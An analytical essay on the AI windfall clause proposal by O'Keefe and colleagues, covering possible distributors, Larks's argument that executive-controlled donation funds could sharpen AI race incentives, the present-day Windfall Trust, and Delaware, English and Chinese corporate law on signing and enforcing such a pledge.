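A windfall clause could make an AI race more dangerous if the winning company's chief executive directed the donations. A chief executive who owned 1% of the company would normally receive $1 billion of a $100 billion profit. If the company had pledged half its profits to a fund that the chief executive ran, that income would fall to $500 million, but the chief executive would also control $50 billion in donations. O'Keefe and colleagues try to avoid this by having the company pay the money to an outside distributor. However, they leave open who would choose the distributor's leaders, and a company that chose them could keep much of its influence over the money.

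### Three possible distributors

In an appendix to the 2020 report, O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three distributors. They expect signatories to choose one, combine them or design something else.

With the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund, the company would pay a panel of managers, who would make grants to projects that improve people's lives at low cost. The managers would be experts in fields such as public health, economics and psychology. Several managers would have to approve each grant, and the others might be able to veto a suspicious one. No manager could approve a grant that mainly benefited their own country. A cap on each grant would limit how much a corrupt manager could give away.

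In the United States, usually only a state's attorney general can sue a charity's managers for misusing its money, and attorneys general have little incentive to do so. O'Keefe and colleagues borrow a solution from a law review article by Geoffrey Manne. The fund's charter would name a "contract plaintiff", an outside party with the right to monitor the managers and sue them if they neglected the fund's purpose.

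Every living person, or perhaps every adult, would be an equal beneficiary of the Windfall Trust. The company would pay the trust, and its trustees would decide how much to hand out and how much to invest for later. Any beneficiary could object, because trustees owe them legal duties. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest creating several trusts in different countries, so that the company could stop paying any trust that a government seized.

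The AI for Good Fund would apply AI to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which include ending poverty and hunger. The company would pay an oversight body, whose board might include national governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives. The oversight body would divide the money among specialist teams, or "pods", in fields such as health and infrastructure, and could merge or close pods. Each pod would choose its own projects. A contract plaintiff could sue if the oversight body acted improperly.

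### How well would they work?

O'Keefe and colleagues want a distributor to be effective, accountable, legitimate and attractive to companies.

The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund looks the most effective, because its experts could send money wherever it did the most good. They would first have to agree on what counts as good, including whether to help animals and future generations. They might also have to spend something in every country to keep political support, even though the cheapest ways to help people are mostly in the poorest ones. The Windfall Trust would spread its money more thinly. Splitting $50 billion equally among more than eight billion people would give each about $6, while giving it only to the poorest billion would provide $50 each. The AI for Good Fund's pods would have to use AI or deal with its effects, even where vaccines or cash would help more.

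The Windfall Trust gives the most people a right to object, but with only $6 at stake, each person would have very little reason to hire a lawyer. A contract plaintiff seems a more practical way to hold the managers accountable, since one organisation would have the job of watching them. But a company could choose a friendly organisation for that role.

O'Keefe and colleagues take legitimacy to mean that everyone should have some voice, because everyone is supposed to benefit. The expert fund does worst by this standard unless the public elects some of its managers. The AI for Good Fund would have some elected board members and pursue goals that governments have already agreed on. The Windfall Trust gives people equal shares of the money but little say over what the trustees do with the rest.

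Some of the features that would attract companies could also weaken the pledge. Publicity is mostly harmless, such as the photographs and videos the expert fund would supply of its projects. But the AI for Good Fund might offer AI companies seats on its board, and its pods might need the signatory's AI. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting the company deduct donated AI services from what it owes, but only when a pod has asked for them. Even then, a company would save $8 billion if it could count services that cost it $2 billion as a $10 billion donation.

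The Windfall Trust could offer the company's owners "a lucrative buyout". If it paid a fair price, the owners would recover none of the pledged money, because they would give up a stake worth as much as they received. But any overpayment would return some of that money to them. For example, if the company had paid the trust $50 billion out of $100 billion in profit, and the trust then overpaid by $10 billion, the owners would in effect have given up 40% of the profit instead of 50%.

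O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest allowing companies "some influence over how the windfall is spent". This fits poorly with their view that decisions about who benefits should lie "beyond private hands".

### Larks's argument

Larks, who writes online under that name, thinks company leaders would have far more than some influence over the donated money. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (Larks, 2023) starts with how companies normally divide their profits. Most of the money belongs to a wide range of shareholders, including anyone whose pension is in an index fund, which holds small stakes in many companies. The chief executive runs the business, but the board supervises dividends and large purchases. A founder might own 10% of the company, and a hired manager would own much less.

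If managers steered the donations, they would control perhaps half of the profits instead of getting a few percent. They couldn't buy luxuries for themselves with the money, but very rich people often want to promote political causes, and Larks thinks that for such people a fund limited to philanthropy would be roughly as good as personal wealth.

Larks doubts that the safeguards in the 2020 report would help. Legal duties and transparency rules can stop managers from enriching themselves, but are less suited to stopping them from favouring their own causes. A requirement to spend the money "effectively" is too subjective to enforce, and Larks doubts that "all humanity" could bring a class action.

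The clause would then raise the personal prize for winning, since the winner would get "a massive slush fund for political pet projects". It would also make losing worse. Without a clause, the losing chief executive probably owns some of the winner's shares, through a retirement account or other investments, and gains when the winner does well. With the clause, half of that gain would go to a fund that a rival controls.

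### What the chief executive gains

Suppose a company makes $100 billion of profit in the top bracket of the 2020 schedule, where it owes half. Its chief executive owns 1% of the shares. Ignoring tax, the money divides as follows.

| Arrangement | Chief executive's own income | Donations the chief executive directs | Donations others direct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No clause | $1 billion | None | None |
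| Independent distributor | $0.5 billion | None | $50 billion |
| Fund the chief executive directs | $0.5 billion | $50 billion | None |
| Shareholders direct donations in proportion to their holdings | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $49.5 billion |

The clause halves the chief executive's financial prize no matter who distributes the donated money. But if the chief executive directs the fund that distributes it, they also gain control over a sum a hundred times larger than their remaining income.

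Whether this makes winning more attractive depends on how much the chief executive values directing a donation. Let *s* be the chief executive's share of the company, τ the pledged share and *v* the value of directing one dollar of donations, measured in dollars of personal income. The chief executive prefers the clause when

*s*(1 − τ) + τ*v* > *s*

which simplifies to *v* > *s*. The size of the pledge cancels out. With 1% of the shares, the chief executive gains if directing a dollar is worth more than one cent of their own money. At Anthropic, where Dario Amodei owns about 2%, the threshold would be two cents. Ben West, who summarised Larks's argument in a comment, used a founder with 10%, for whom it would be ten cents. Anyone with strong philanthropic or political interests would probably pass these tests easily.

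The loss on a rival's shares in the winner matters much less. A losing chief executive who owned 0.01% of the winner would receive $10 million of the $100 billion without a clause and $5 million with one. Any pledge of half the profits would cost the loser that $5 million, whoever spent the donations. In reply to a similar objection, Larks argued that unequal shareholding helps, because rival executives and their investors own much more than ordinary savers and are the people whose incentives matter. That is true, but $5 million is small next to a $50 billion fund.

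### What this does to the race

In the race model by Bova and colleagues, a pledge improves safety partly because the loser values the donations as much as the winner does. That assumption fails if the winner chooses the causes. The table below uses the earlier two-developer race, in which each developer pledges half the prize.

| Who spends the donated half | Value of winning | Value of losing | Disaster risk |
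| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody, because there is no pledge | 1 | 0.5 | 22.9% |
| One distributor shared by both developers | 0.9 | 0.65 | 13.2% |
| A separate independent fund for each developer | 0.9 | 0.5 | 20.6% |
| The winner, on causes the loser likes no better than the winner's wealth | 1 | 0.5 | 22.9% |
| The winner, on causes worth nothing to the loser | 1 | 0.25 | 32.8% |

In the last two rows, the winner values directing the money as much as keeping it. If the loser minds the donations only as much as it would mind the winner's wealth, the pledge doesn't affect the race. If the loser gets nothing from the donations, the pledge makes disaster considerably more likely. This could happen if the developers' leaders were political opponents, as Larks thinks technology executives often are.

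The row with separate funds assumes that each developer values its own fund's causes as much as it would value a shared distributor's, but values the causes of its rival's fund no more than its rival's wealth. No executive controls the money, but the risk falls only to 20.6% because the developers still care whose fund receives it. So most of the safety benefit in this example comes from the developers sharing a distributor, rather than from the distributor's independence.

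### The replies

One commenter pointed out that in all three sketches in the 2020 report, the money goes to a body that the developer doesn't control, so it was wrong to describe the chief executive as spending the windfall. Larks replied that the original criticism was aimed at attempts to carry out the idea in practice. Larks knew of no company that had both made such a promise and set up a legally binding trust. Larks added that even a company that meant to create a trust would presumably leave its management "a huge amount of discretion" over who ran the trust.

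The commenter was right about the proposal, and Larks reasonably worried about how companies would carry it out. Anthropic, for example, wholly owns its public benefit fund. A windfall clause has to name a distributor, but a company could name a foundation whose board it had picked.

Another commenter asked whether supervision by the company's own board would help. Larks thought it would, but only a little. The board might stop the chief executive from buying yachts, but would probably not interfere in a choice between funding opera and a civil liberties group. Boards are also weak at many technology companies, because the founders control most of the votes or have filled the board with friends.

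The commenter who had pointed to the three sketches also proposed letting shareholders direct the donations in proportion to their holdings. Larks agreed that this would improve the chief executive's incentives. In the example, it cuts the amount the chief executive directs from $50 billion to $0.5 billion. The right to direct donations would have to depend on shares rather than votes, because Anthropic's founders, for example, hold a majority of the votes and could otherwise direct all the donations.

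This proposal might change very little. As Larks noted, shareholders who already give to charity could count the company's donations towards what they would have given anyway. A founder who had promised to give away 80% of a $1 billion income could direct $500 million through the clause, give another $300 million personally and keep $200 million, the same prize for winning as before. People without shares would also have no say, and fund managers might choose for those who owned shares through index funds. Even the commenter who proposed the idea was unsure that venture capitalists would spend the money better than chief executives.

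### What would keep the money independent

Larks proposes fixing the beneficiaries in advance, and expects that the incentive to race would fall significantly if every company chose the same ones. Larks agrees with Bova and colleagues on the most important feature, that the money should go to the same place whichever company wins.

The best time to agree on who will distribute the money is when the companies sign. A developer that might lose the race has good reason to reject a distributor run by its rival's friends, so each company can check the others. Once one company is clearly ahead, it has less reason to compromise. Requiring every developer to join would also help, since no company could then set up a separate fund on its own terms.

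The contract would also have to settle who replaces the distributor's managers. A neutral board offers little protection if the company can fill vacancies. The managers could choose their own successors, but they would then answer to nobody outside the board. If governments, elected representatives and rival developers each appointed some of the managers, the board would be harder for any one company to control, but its members might agree on very little.

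Another approach is to leave the managers fewer decisions. If a rule requires equal cash payments to everyone, a chief executive has almost no control over where the money goes. Larks considered this option and insisted on cash, because a promise to spend money on people's behalf would let managers choose how to spend it. Larks worried that equal payments to everyone in the world could be hard to carry out. Of the alternatives, Larks thought the United Nations would represent most people but waste a lot of money, and that sharing the windfall among investors in all AI developers would probably break competition law.

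Equal payments would do less good than well-chosen grants, at least by the standards of the people choosing the grants. But they may still be the better choice if the main aim is a safer race, because no developer would fear the distributor. An expert fund could do more for the poorest people with the same money, provided that the companies did not choose its experts.

### The present-day Windfall Trust

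An organisation called the Windfall Trust works mainly on policy and does not appear to be a fund that a developer could name as its distributor. It began as a project of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, which was turning it into a separate nonprofit in late 2024. The institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes a plan for a fund in which everyone born on Earth would be entitled to a share. Money from windfall clauses could start the fund, and its first payments would go to the most economically vulnerable people.

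Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* outlines an early version of the plan to create legal entities that could receive windfall clause money. The planners wanted to learn more about several legal forms, including a Swiss association, a Guernsey trust and a waqf, which is a perpetual trust under Islamic law. They thought the entities could also be used to run a global basic income if no windfall ever came.

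In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova, one of the organisation's founding researchers, now calls the original clause "likely insufficient" because companies can shift, hide or reinvest their profits. She proposes a global dividend that would make regular payments to individuals, starting in the poorest communities and expanding as money allowed. Taxes or shares in AI companies could fund it. AI developers could also require large companies that replace many of their workers with AI to pay into it as a condition of using the technology.

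Yelizarova wants people to have a legal right to the dividend, but Russia's experience after the fall of the Soviet Union shows that handing out rights is not enough. The government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and did not understand what the vouchers were worth, so they sold them cheaply to brokers, and ownership became highly concentrated. A similar scheme did better in Czechoslovakia, which had a more stable economy and ran a large public education campaign. A worldwide trust could avoid Russia's problem by barring people from selling their claims.

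By the time of the podcast *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the organisation was a "policy accelerator" that helped governments and societies prepare for AI's economic effects. IACC's profile of the organisation's founder and chief executive, *Adrian Brown*, lists job losses, concentrated wealth and shrinking tax revenue among the group's concerns. The group has also published a collection of policy proposals for governments, described in *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*.

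The Windfall Trust still takes an interest in who should decide. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project on a survey that asked 1,041 people in 64 countries what economic future they wanted from AI, according to the latter's *Built on Shared Knowledge*. The trust's *Brief #12* notes that American proposals for public stakes in AI companies raise questions about inequality between countries, since the gains would go to American citizens.

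In July 2026 it held a workshop in Washington with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* reports that the 46 participants included people from leading AI developers, trade unions and international organisations. Taxes on AI-generated wealth drew support in the discussions about the United States, but participants did not agree on a single method. Some opposed government ownership of AI companies. Many worried that their proposals might be too small for a future in which AI destroyed jobs faster than new ones appeared.

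## May directors lawfully promise the money?

Directors of a Delaware company can probably sign a windfall clause lawfully while a windfall is still unlikely. Courts there rarely overturn a gift if the directors were well informed, had no personal stake in it and honestly thought it would help the company. The legal case for signing is weaker at a company that expects enormous profits, because its directors would be promising away something that shareholders already value highly. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations. This form gives their directors more freedom to sign but doesn't require them to give anything away.

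### What directors owe shareholders

Directors manage other people's money, so they have fiduciary duties, which require them to act for someone else's benefit. In an ordinary Delaware company, they owe these duties to the company and its shareholders. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, quote court decisions that require directors to "seek to maximize the value of the corporation over the long-term". Directors may be generous to workers, customers or the public, but only as a way of ultimately serving shareholders.

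A windfall clause seems to conflict with directors' duty to shareholders. Shareholders own whatever remains after the company has paid everyone else, and the clause would give part of it to outsiders.

O'Keefe and colleagues start their defence with a company's legal powers. Delaware Code's *Subchapter II. Powers* lets every company donate to charity, science, education or the public welfare, and sets no limit on the amount. But directors can still breach their duties while using a lawful power, for example by overpaying a director's cousin for an office building.

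The defence therefore depends on the business judgment rule, under which American courts defer to directors' informed, good-faith and disinterested decisions. The Delaware Supreme Court described the rule in *Kahn v. Sullivan* (Holland, 1991) as a presumption in the directors' favour. A shareholder who sues must show that the directors were careless about the facts, acted in bad faith or had a personal interest. Otherwise, the judge will not normally ask whether the decision was wise.

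A board can justify a gift by citing an intangible or uncertain benefit, such as goodwill. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, American courts had heard only a handful of modern challenges to corporate gifts by 2020 and had not struck down any of the gifts.

Directors lose the rule's protection if they have a personal interest in the gift, and a director who works for the recipient charity would probably have one. But courts have not treated a seat on a charity's board as a personal benefit, and they seem willing to let managers choose their "pet charities". Company law would therefore do little to stop a chief executive from giving windfall money to favourite causes, which was Larks's main fear.

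### How large a gift is reasonable?

Delaware courts also require a corporate gift to be reasonable. Since a 1969 decision, they have used federal tax law as a "helpful guide" to what is reasonable. Companies can deduct gifts of up to 10% of their taxable income, so a gift within that limit is easier to defend. But a dispute over an art museum showed that the limit is not a legal maximum for gifts.

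Armand Hammer ran the oil company Occidental Petroleum and had a large art collection. In 1988, after failing to agree on terms with the Los Angeles County Museum of Art, he proposed that Occidental build a museum for the collection next to its headquarters. A committee of eight outside directors approved the plan in February 1989. Occidental would spend about $50 million on construction and $35.6 million on an annuity to fund the museum's early years. The total was about 15% of the company's 1988 pre-tax earnings of $574 million.

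Shareholders sued, and the two sides in *Sullivan v. Hammer* disagreed about the size of the gift. One estimate was 7% of Occidental's net income, and another was 15% to 17%. The gift was hard to value because the plan included a parking garage for Occidental's own use, a rent-free lease to the museum and an option for the museum to buy the headquarters in thirty years. The Los Angeles Times' *Occidental, Not Hammer's Foundation, Purchased Art* put the disputed commitment at between $55 million and $160 million. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, found the gift "within the range of reasonableness" without choosing between the percentages.

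This helps a company that wants to sign a windfall clause, but it is a weak precedent. The shareholders who sued had agreed to settle, so the court only had to decide whether the settlement was fair. It called the terms "meager" but approved them because it thought the shareholders would probably have lost at trial. When other shareholders appealed, the Supreme Court considered only whether the lower court had abused its discretion. There was little other law to draw on. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported from the settlement hearing that the business judgment rule had come up only once before in a case about a corporate gift, and that both sides were citing it.

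The court also accepted that Occidental would gain goodwill and could use the museum to promote its business, though it doubted a claim that putting the company's name on the building was worth $10 million. The committee had a 96-page memorandum from a law firm, questioned outside advisers and later hired its own independent lawyers. A board considering a windfall clause would be wise to keep a similar record of the care it takes.

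In O'Keefe and colleagues' main example, a company pays $488 billion on a $5 trillion profit. That is 9.8%, just within the 10% guide, but payments on larger windfalls would exceed it. A company whose profits equalled 20% of gross world product would owe about a third of them, twice the share that Occidental gave on the highest estimate.

### The cost on the day of signing

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost when the directors made the promise, rather than by these percentages, which apply only once the company has become enormously rich.

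It makes sense to judge business decisions this way because, once a gamble has failed, it is easy to believe the directors should have foreseen the failure. If courts judged them with hindsight, directors would avoid risks worth taking, and shareholders would earn less on average.

For a company with a 1% chance of the windfall in the main example, signing costs the equivalent of about $108 million a year. That is within the 10% guide if the company's taxable income is more than $1.1 billion a year. The guide is less useful for a start-up with no taxable income, for which 10% would be zero.

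O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in 2005. An option is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price. Earlier that year, the company had been valued at $100 million. When Zuckerberg used the options in 2012 and 2013, they were worth more than $5.3 billion before tax. This would have been an absurd amount to pay the head of a small start-up, but the options were probably reasonable when Facebook granted them because such success was unlikely.

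The example is good evidence that a lawful promise can become extremely expensive, but weaker evidence that shareholders get enough in return. Options reward a manager for work that raises the share price, which also benefits shareholders. A windfall clause pays an outsider, and its benefits to shareholders are much harder to demonstrate.

### What if the company expects to win?

The argument from low expected cost fails for a company with a good chance of a windfall. If the company has a 20% chance of owing the same money starting in ten years, the expected cost is about $414 billion. To stay within the 10% guide, it would need about $414 billion in yearly taxable income, far more than Nvidia earns at its latest pace.

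The company could instead compare the promise with its expected future profits. The promised share would then be the same whatever the company's odds of a windfall. A 20% chance of a $5 trillion profit comes with a 20% chance of owing $488 billion, so the share is still 9.8%. This is a better defence for a leading developer, at least if its windfall is no larger than in this example. The Occidental case doesn't settle which comparison a court would use, because it concerned an immediate gift by a company with steady profits.

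The directors would also need to believe that signing was good for the company. Goodwill and cheaper recruitment are unlikely to be worth $414 billion, but protection from governments could be. If signing removed a one-in-ten risk that a government would seize the entire windfall, the expected benefit would roughly equal the cost. A private promise probably would not reduce the risk by that much, but a court would not expect directors to prove that it would. They would only need to have studied the question and honestly reached that conclusion.

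So the clause might survive a challenge even at a leading developer, but the directors would have to rely on the court's deference to their judgment and could no longer argue that the promise was cheap. A company that had told investors to expect extraordinary profits would also struggle to persuade a judge that it had thought a windfall unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves warn that courts may depart from precedent when faced with such an unusual contract.

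### Would shareholder approval help?

A board in this position could ask shareholders to approve the clause. They would then find it harder to complain about a promise they had knowingly accepted. Later buyers would not have voted, but they could take the clause into account when deciding what to pay for their shares.

Delaware strengthened the effect of some shareholder votes in 2025. As Greco and Guarnera explain, section 144 of its corporation law now generally protects a transaction that disinterested shareholders have approved. The section mainly concerns conflicts of interest, so it would help most if a founder or director had ties to the distributor. A vote might add less if the distributor were independent, because disinterested directors could already rely on the business judgment rule.

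The company could also put the commitment in its charter, the founding document that sets out its purposes and how it is governed. In a 2023 opinion, the Delaware Court of Chancery explains that people can shape a fiduciary's duties by stating a purpose or by authorising particular acts that would otherwise be a breach. A charter could therefore make sharing a windfall one of the company's purposes and permit directors to sign the clause. The charter could not remove their duty of loyalty, so they still could not use the clause to enrich themselves.

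A charter provision would protect directors better than it would protect the distributor. The board and shareholders can together repeal the provision, and they have the most to gain from doing so when a windfall approaches. A contract with an outside distributor is harder to undo because the company cannot cancel it alone. The strongest arrangement would combine a charter provision that authorises the promise with a contract that creates the debt.

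### What a public benefit corporation changes

Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires a public benefit corporation's directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. The directors can therefore count a gain to the public as a reason for signing a windfall clause, even if signing never makes the company money.

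In the race model's earlier example of two developers with existing businesses, pledging half of a $1 trillion prize makes the race safer but lowers each company's expected value from about $1.16 trillion to $1.05 trillion. To justify the pledge, an ordinary board would need to find roughly $100 billion of other benefits to shareholders. A public benefit corporation's board could weigh that loss against a safer race and an expected donation of about $420 billion from whichever company won.

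The law also makes this balancing hard to challenge. Directors satisfy their duties if their decision is informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Greco and Guarnera describe this as effectively a statutory business judgment rule.

The Court of Chancery relied on that protection in *Drakes Landing*, decided in July 2026. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that was short of cash, had accepted a deal that let two of its lenders raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Some shareholders claimed that *Revlon* required the directors to seek the best price for control. The court held that directors of public benefit corporations have no duty to maximise the price at the expense of the other interests, and dismissed the claims.

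*Revlon* was O'Keefe and colleagues' main reason for not giving the distributor votes. That obstacle is now smaller for OpenAI and Anthropic, but one trial-court decision, *Drakes Landing*, does not remove it completely. The shareholders in that case conceded that the committee approving the deal was independent and did not challenge how it had balanced the public's interests. The court left open whether judges should examine that balance more closely in other cases. Weil, a law firm, notes that nearly two dozen Delaware public benefit corporations are publicly traded or plan to be, but there are still very few decisions about their directors' duties.

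The public benefit corporation form does not require a company to share its profits. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its board could decide that reinvesting every dollar in research best served this purpose. A public benefit corporation must report on its progress to shareholders at least every two years, but it does not have to publish the report or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws say so.

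The public cannot sue over how the directors balance the three interests, because directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. Only shareholders can sue, and they need to own at least 2% of the company between them. For a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 2% stake in Anthropic would cost $30 billion, while $2 million buys about 24,000 shares at the offer price of $83. A distributor that owned enough shares could sue, but a judge would defer to any informed and disinterested decision by the directors.

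*Amoral Drift* reports that scholars therefore doubt the corporate form can hold directors to their promises. Some consider it nearly redundant, since the business judgment rule already lets the directors of an ordinary company consider other people's interests. The form is thus less of an advantage than it first appears, though it should still matter for a gift too large to justify by its benefits to shareholders.

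Directors may also stop being generous even though the law allows it. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call this "amoral drift". A bidder may offer a high price for a socially responsible company, planning to make it more profitable by dropping its commitments. A small shareholder who dislikes the plan may still sell, because one person's shares won't decide the outcome. Directors who want to keep control therefore drop the commitments themselves before a bidder appears. Some do so even without the threat of a bid, because they mistakenly think the law requires them to maximise the share price.

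Anthropic's founders hold enough votes to make a hostile takeover unlikely, but its staff and suppliers could still push the company away from giving. A windfall clause would help because the company would owe the money even if later directors no longer wanted to give it.

### Can today's board bind its successors?

The directors who sign a windfall clause may have retired by the time it falls due. This is not unusual, since a company that signs a thirty-year lease has to keep paying rent under later boards. But Delaware law gives each board the power to manage the company, and a contract that takes away too much of this power may be invalid.

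The leading dispute involved Moelis & Company, an investment bank. Before going public in 2014, it promised its founder, Ken Moelis, that it would get his consent for 18 kinds of decision, including hiring senior officers and paying dividends. The Court of Chancery struck down most of the agreement in 2024. Stark, Ronan and colleagues describe the court's two-step test in *Annual Survey of Judicial Developments Pertaining to Private Equity and Venture Capital*. The court first asked whether the agreement was an internal arrangement for governing the company or an ordinary commercial contract with an outsider. Only internal arrangements faced the second question, whether they substantially prevented directors from using their own best judgment.

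A cash windfall clause would probably have passed the court's test, because the distributor is an outsider and the natural remedy for non-payment is money. The clause may last indefinitely and involves no obvious commercial exchange, and the court associated both features with internal arrangements. But even if a court treated the clause as internal, directors would remain free to run the business. The company would only have to pay out some of its profits, much as it pays tax.

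Delaware's legislature responded to the decision by adding section 122(18) to its corporation law in August 2024. A company can now make contracts with current or prospective shareholders that restrict what it may do or require someone's consent before it acts. These contracts must still be consistent with the charter and with most other Delaware law. The section could cover a distributor that was going to receive shares, but not one that would only ever receive cash, which probably wouldn't need it.

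In January 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the *Moelis* decision because the shareholder had sued too late. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026) explains that the challenge came nine years after the company disclosed the agreement and six years after the time limit for comparable claims had expired. The lower court had considered the agreement void, which would have allowed a challenge at any time. The Supreme Court held that it was only voidable, because the company could lawfully have put the same terms in its charter. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses and Vacates Moelis as Time-Barred* (Gibson Dunn, 2026) notes that the court did not decide whether the agreement was valid.

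This reasoning could greatly help a distributor, because shareholders have little reason to challenge a windfall clause while it seems unlikely to cost them anything. If they waited until a windfall arrived decades later, a court might well rule that they should have sued soon after the company disclosed the clause. O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026), in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund*, add that a company can ratify a voidable act but not a void one. Companies have the power to make donations, so a later vote could probably fix a board's improper approval of the clause.

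The outcome is less certain if later directors decide that paying would breach their duties. *Delaware Amendments* (Jenkins 2024) discusses an argument by Jim An, a lecturer at Stanford Law School, about contracts under section 122(18). In An's example, a company has promised someone a veto over its next chief executive, but the directors conclude in good faith that the vetoed candidate is the best choice. The section's sponsors had assured legislators that fiduciary duties always override contracts, so a court might refuse to enforce the veto. The veto holder might not get compensation either, because the veto's value would be hard to prove. Jenkins doubts that judges would see the conflict in such absolute terms.

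Manesh (2025), in *A New Cardinal Precept in Delaware Corporate Law*, concludes nearly the opposite of An. If directors acted properly when they signed a contract, it remains enforceable even if performing it later harms the company. The directors may break it, but the other side keeps all its remedies. Manesh quotes a Delaware judge's remark that directors' duties do not give them "Houdini-like powers to escape from valid contracts".

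However, Stark and colleagues point out that, according to the official summary of section 122(18), courts may limit even money damages if making or performing the contract breaches a fiduciary duty. Manesh replies that the section's drafters seemed to back away from this claim when they testified to legislators. Manesh's view fits ordinary contract law better. An's problem with proving losses is also smaller for a windfall clause, because the clause states exactly how much the company owes. Either way, the distributor's position depends heavily on whether the original directors acted properly, which gives those directors another reason to document their decision carefully.

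### England and China

English law gives directors at least as much freedom to sign a windfall clause. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, part of a series that its author shelved in 2023, explains that directors must act in the way they honestly believe will promote the company's success. A court will overrule them only if they acted in bad faith or if no reasonable director could have agreed with them. Directors must also consider long-term consequences and the environment. Charitable gifts appear to have no fixed limit, although an absurdly large gift might still breach the directors' duties.

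Paying in shares would be more difficult. By default, a simple majority of shareholders must approve the new shares, and 75% must agree to give up their right to buy them first. Creating a new class of shares also requires 75% approval. Google's DeepMind, the most prominent English developer, could easily get these approvals because Alphabet owns all of it.

English competition law poses a further risk if many developers sign. It prohibits rivals from coordinating in ways that distort trade, and a regulator could argue that a shared clause leaves the industry with less money to invest. If that argument succeeded, the contracts would be void and the companies could face fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. *England & Wales & Windfalls* considers this unlikely, but advises developers not to publicise the clause loudly or urge rivals to join. Developers who sign mainly to earn goodwill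 would find that advice hard to follow. An agreement that took effect only once every rival had joined, as Bova and colleagues propose, would require rivals to coordinate much more openly.

O'Keefe and colleagues wrote in 2020 that Chinese company law encourages corporate giving more than Delaware's does. Article 5 of the Company Law required companies to observe social morality, accept supervision by the government and the public, and "bear social responsibilities". Companies could deduct donations from their taxes, and some local governments gave donors credit towards an official certificate of social responsibility. But nobody could enforce the social duties in Article 5, and officials had mostly used the policy to encourage compliance with environmental and other laws, and less to encourage charity. O'Keefe and colleagues call their analysis "preliminary and cursory" because none of them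 was an expert in Chinese law. It suggests that a Chinese company would be allowed to make large donations, but it doesn't establish that the company's directors could bind it to a windfall clause decades in advance.

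## Could anyone make the winner pay?

If a company earned a windfall and then refused to pay, the distributor would probably win in an American court. The promise would be a binding contract, and the sum owed would be easy to calculate. A company would do better to avoid the debt before it arose, for instance by selling its AI early, reinvesting its profits or persuading the distributor to release it from the promise. Careful drafting could block most of these routes, but no contract would help much against a company that could defy the courts.

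### What makes a promise to give enforceable

American courts don't normally enforce a promise to make a gift. If an uncle promises his niece $10,000 and changes his mind, she usually can't sue him for it.

The safest way around this is for the distributor to give the company something in return, which lawyers call consideration. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the distributor could promise to publicise the company's generosity and set up charitable programmes. What it gives can be worth far less than what it receives. A payment of $1 would be enough in the United States, according to Bridge's *New Sequence—Towards a worldwide, watertight Windfall Clause*, which introduces a series on how the clause would fare in different countries.

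A distributor that gave nothing in return for the promise could still argue that it had relied on it. Section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, makes a promise binding if the person making it should expect others to act on it, they do act on it, and only enforcement can prevent injustice. The section makes a promise to a charity binding even without proof that anyone acted on it. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a donor promises a university $100,000 in five yearly instalments and dies after paying two. The donor's estate owes the rest because the university continued its fundraising campaign.

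California and New York are stricter and still require someone to have acted on the promise. O'Keefe and colleagues think setting up a distributor, or persuading other developers to sign, would be enough. The small payments due under the 1% bracket should also help, since the distributor would hire staff and make plans based on them.

Relying on section 90 alone would be risky with so much money at stake. Under the general rule, a court may limit the remedy "as justice requires", so a distributor that had spent $20 million on preparations might recover that sum rather than the $488 billion it was promised. The Restatement's comments indicate that courts don't consider partial enforcement when the promise is to a charity. But O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether a trust for everyone alive would count as a charity, a question that a genuine exchange of obligations avoids.

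### Could a shareholder stop the payments?

Even if the company is willing to pay, a shareholder could ask Delaware's Court of Chancery for an injunction forbidding the payment. The shareholder would have to show that the directors were breaching their duties, that damages could not repair the harm, and that fairness favoured the order.

O'Keefe and colleagues expect the shareholder to fail on the first point, but they consider what would happen if the court disagreed. Damages can normally compensate for a financial loss, but Delaware courts seem to treat any threatened breach of directors' duties as irreparable. The argument then depends on fairness, and O'Keefe and colleagues think the court would protect the distributor, an innocent outsider with rights under a contract.

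Their main example is a 2012 dispute over the energy company El Paso, which had agreed to merge with Kinder Morgan. The court thought El Paso's shareholders would probably win their case and, if it didn't intervene, suffer irreparable harm. It still refused to let El Paso breach the merger agreement by looking for other buyers, because Kinder Morgan had never agreed to a deal that allowed this.

A court might have less sympathy for a distributor than for Kinder Morgan, which was buying a company, because the distributor might have given only $1 and some publicity. In *Revlon*, the court blocked a friendly bidder's contractual rights and apparently did not regard the bidder as innocent, because it had helped to shut out a rival. A distributor run by the founders' friends could have a similar problem. O'Keefe and colleagues write that a Delaware court "will not enjoin" the payments, which is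 too confident given these cases, though an injunction does seem unlikely.

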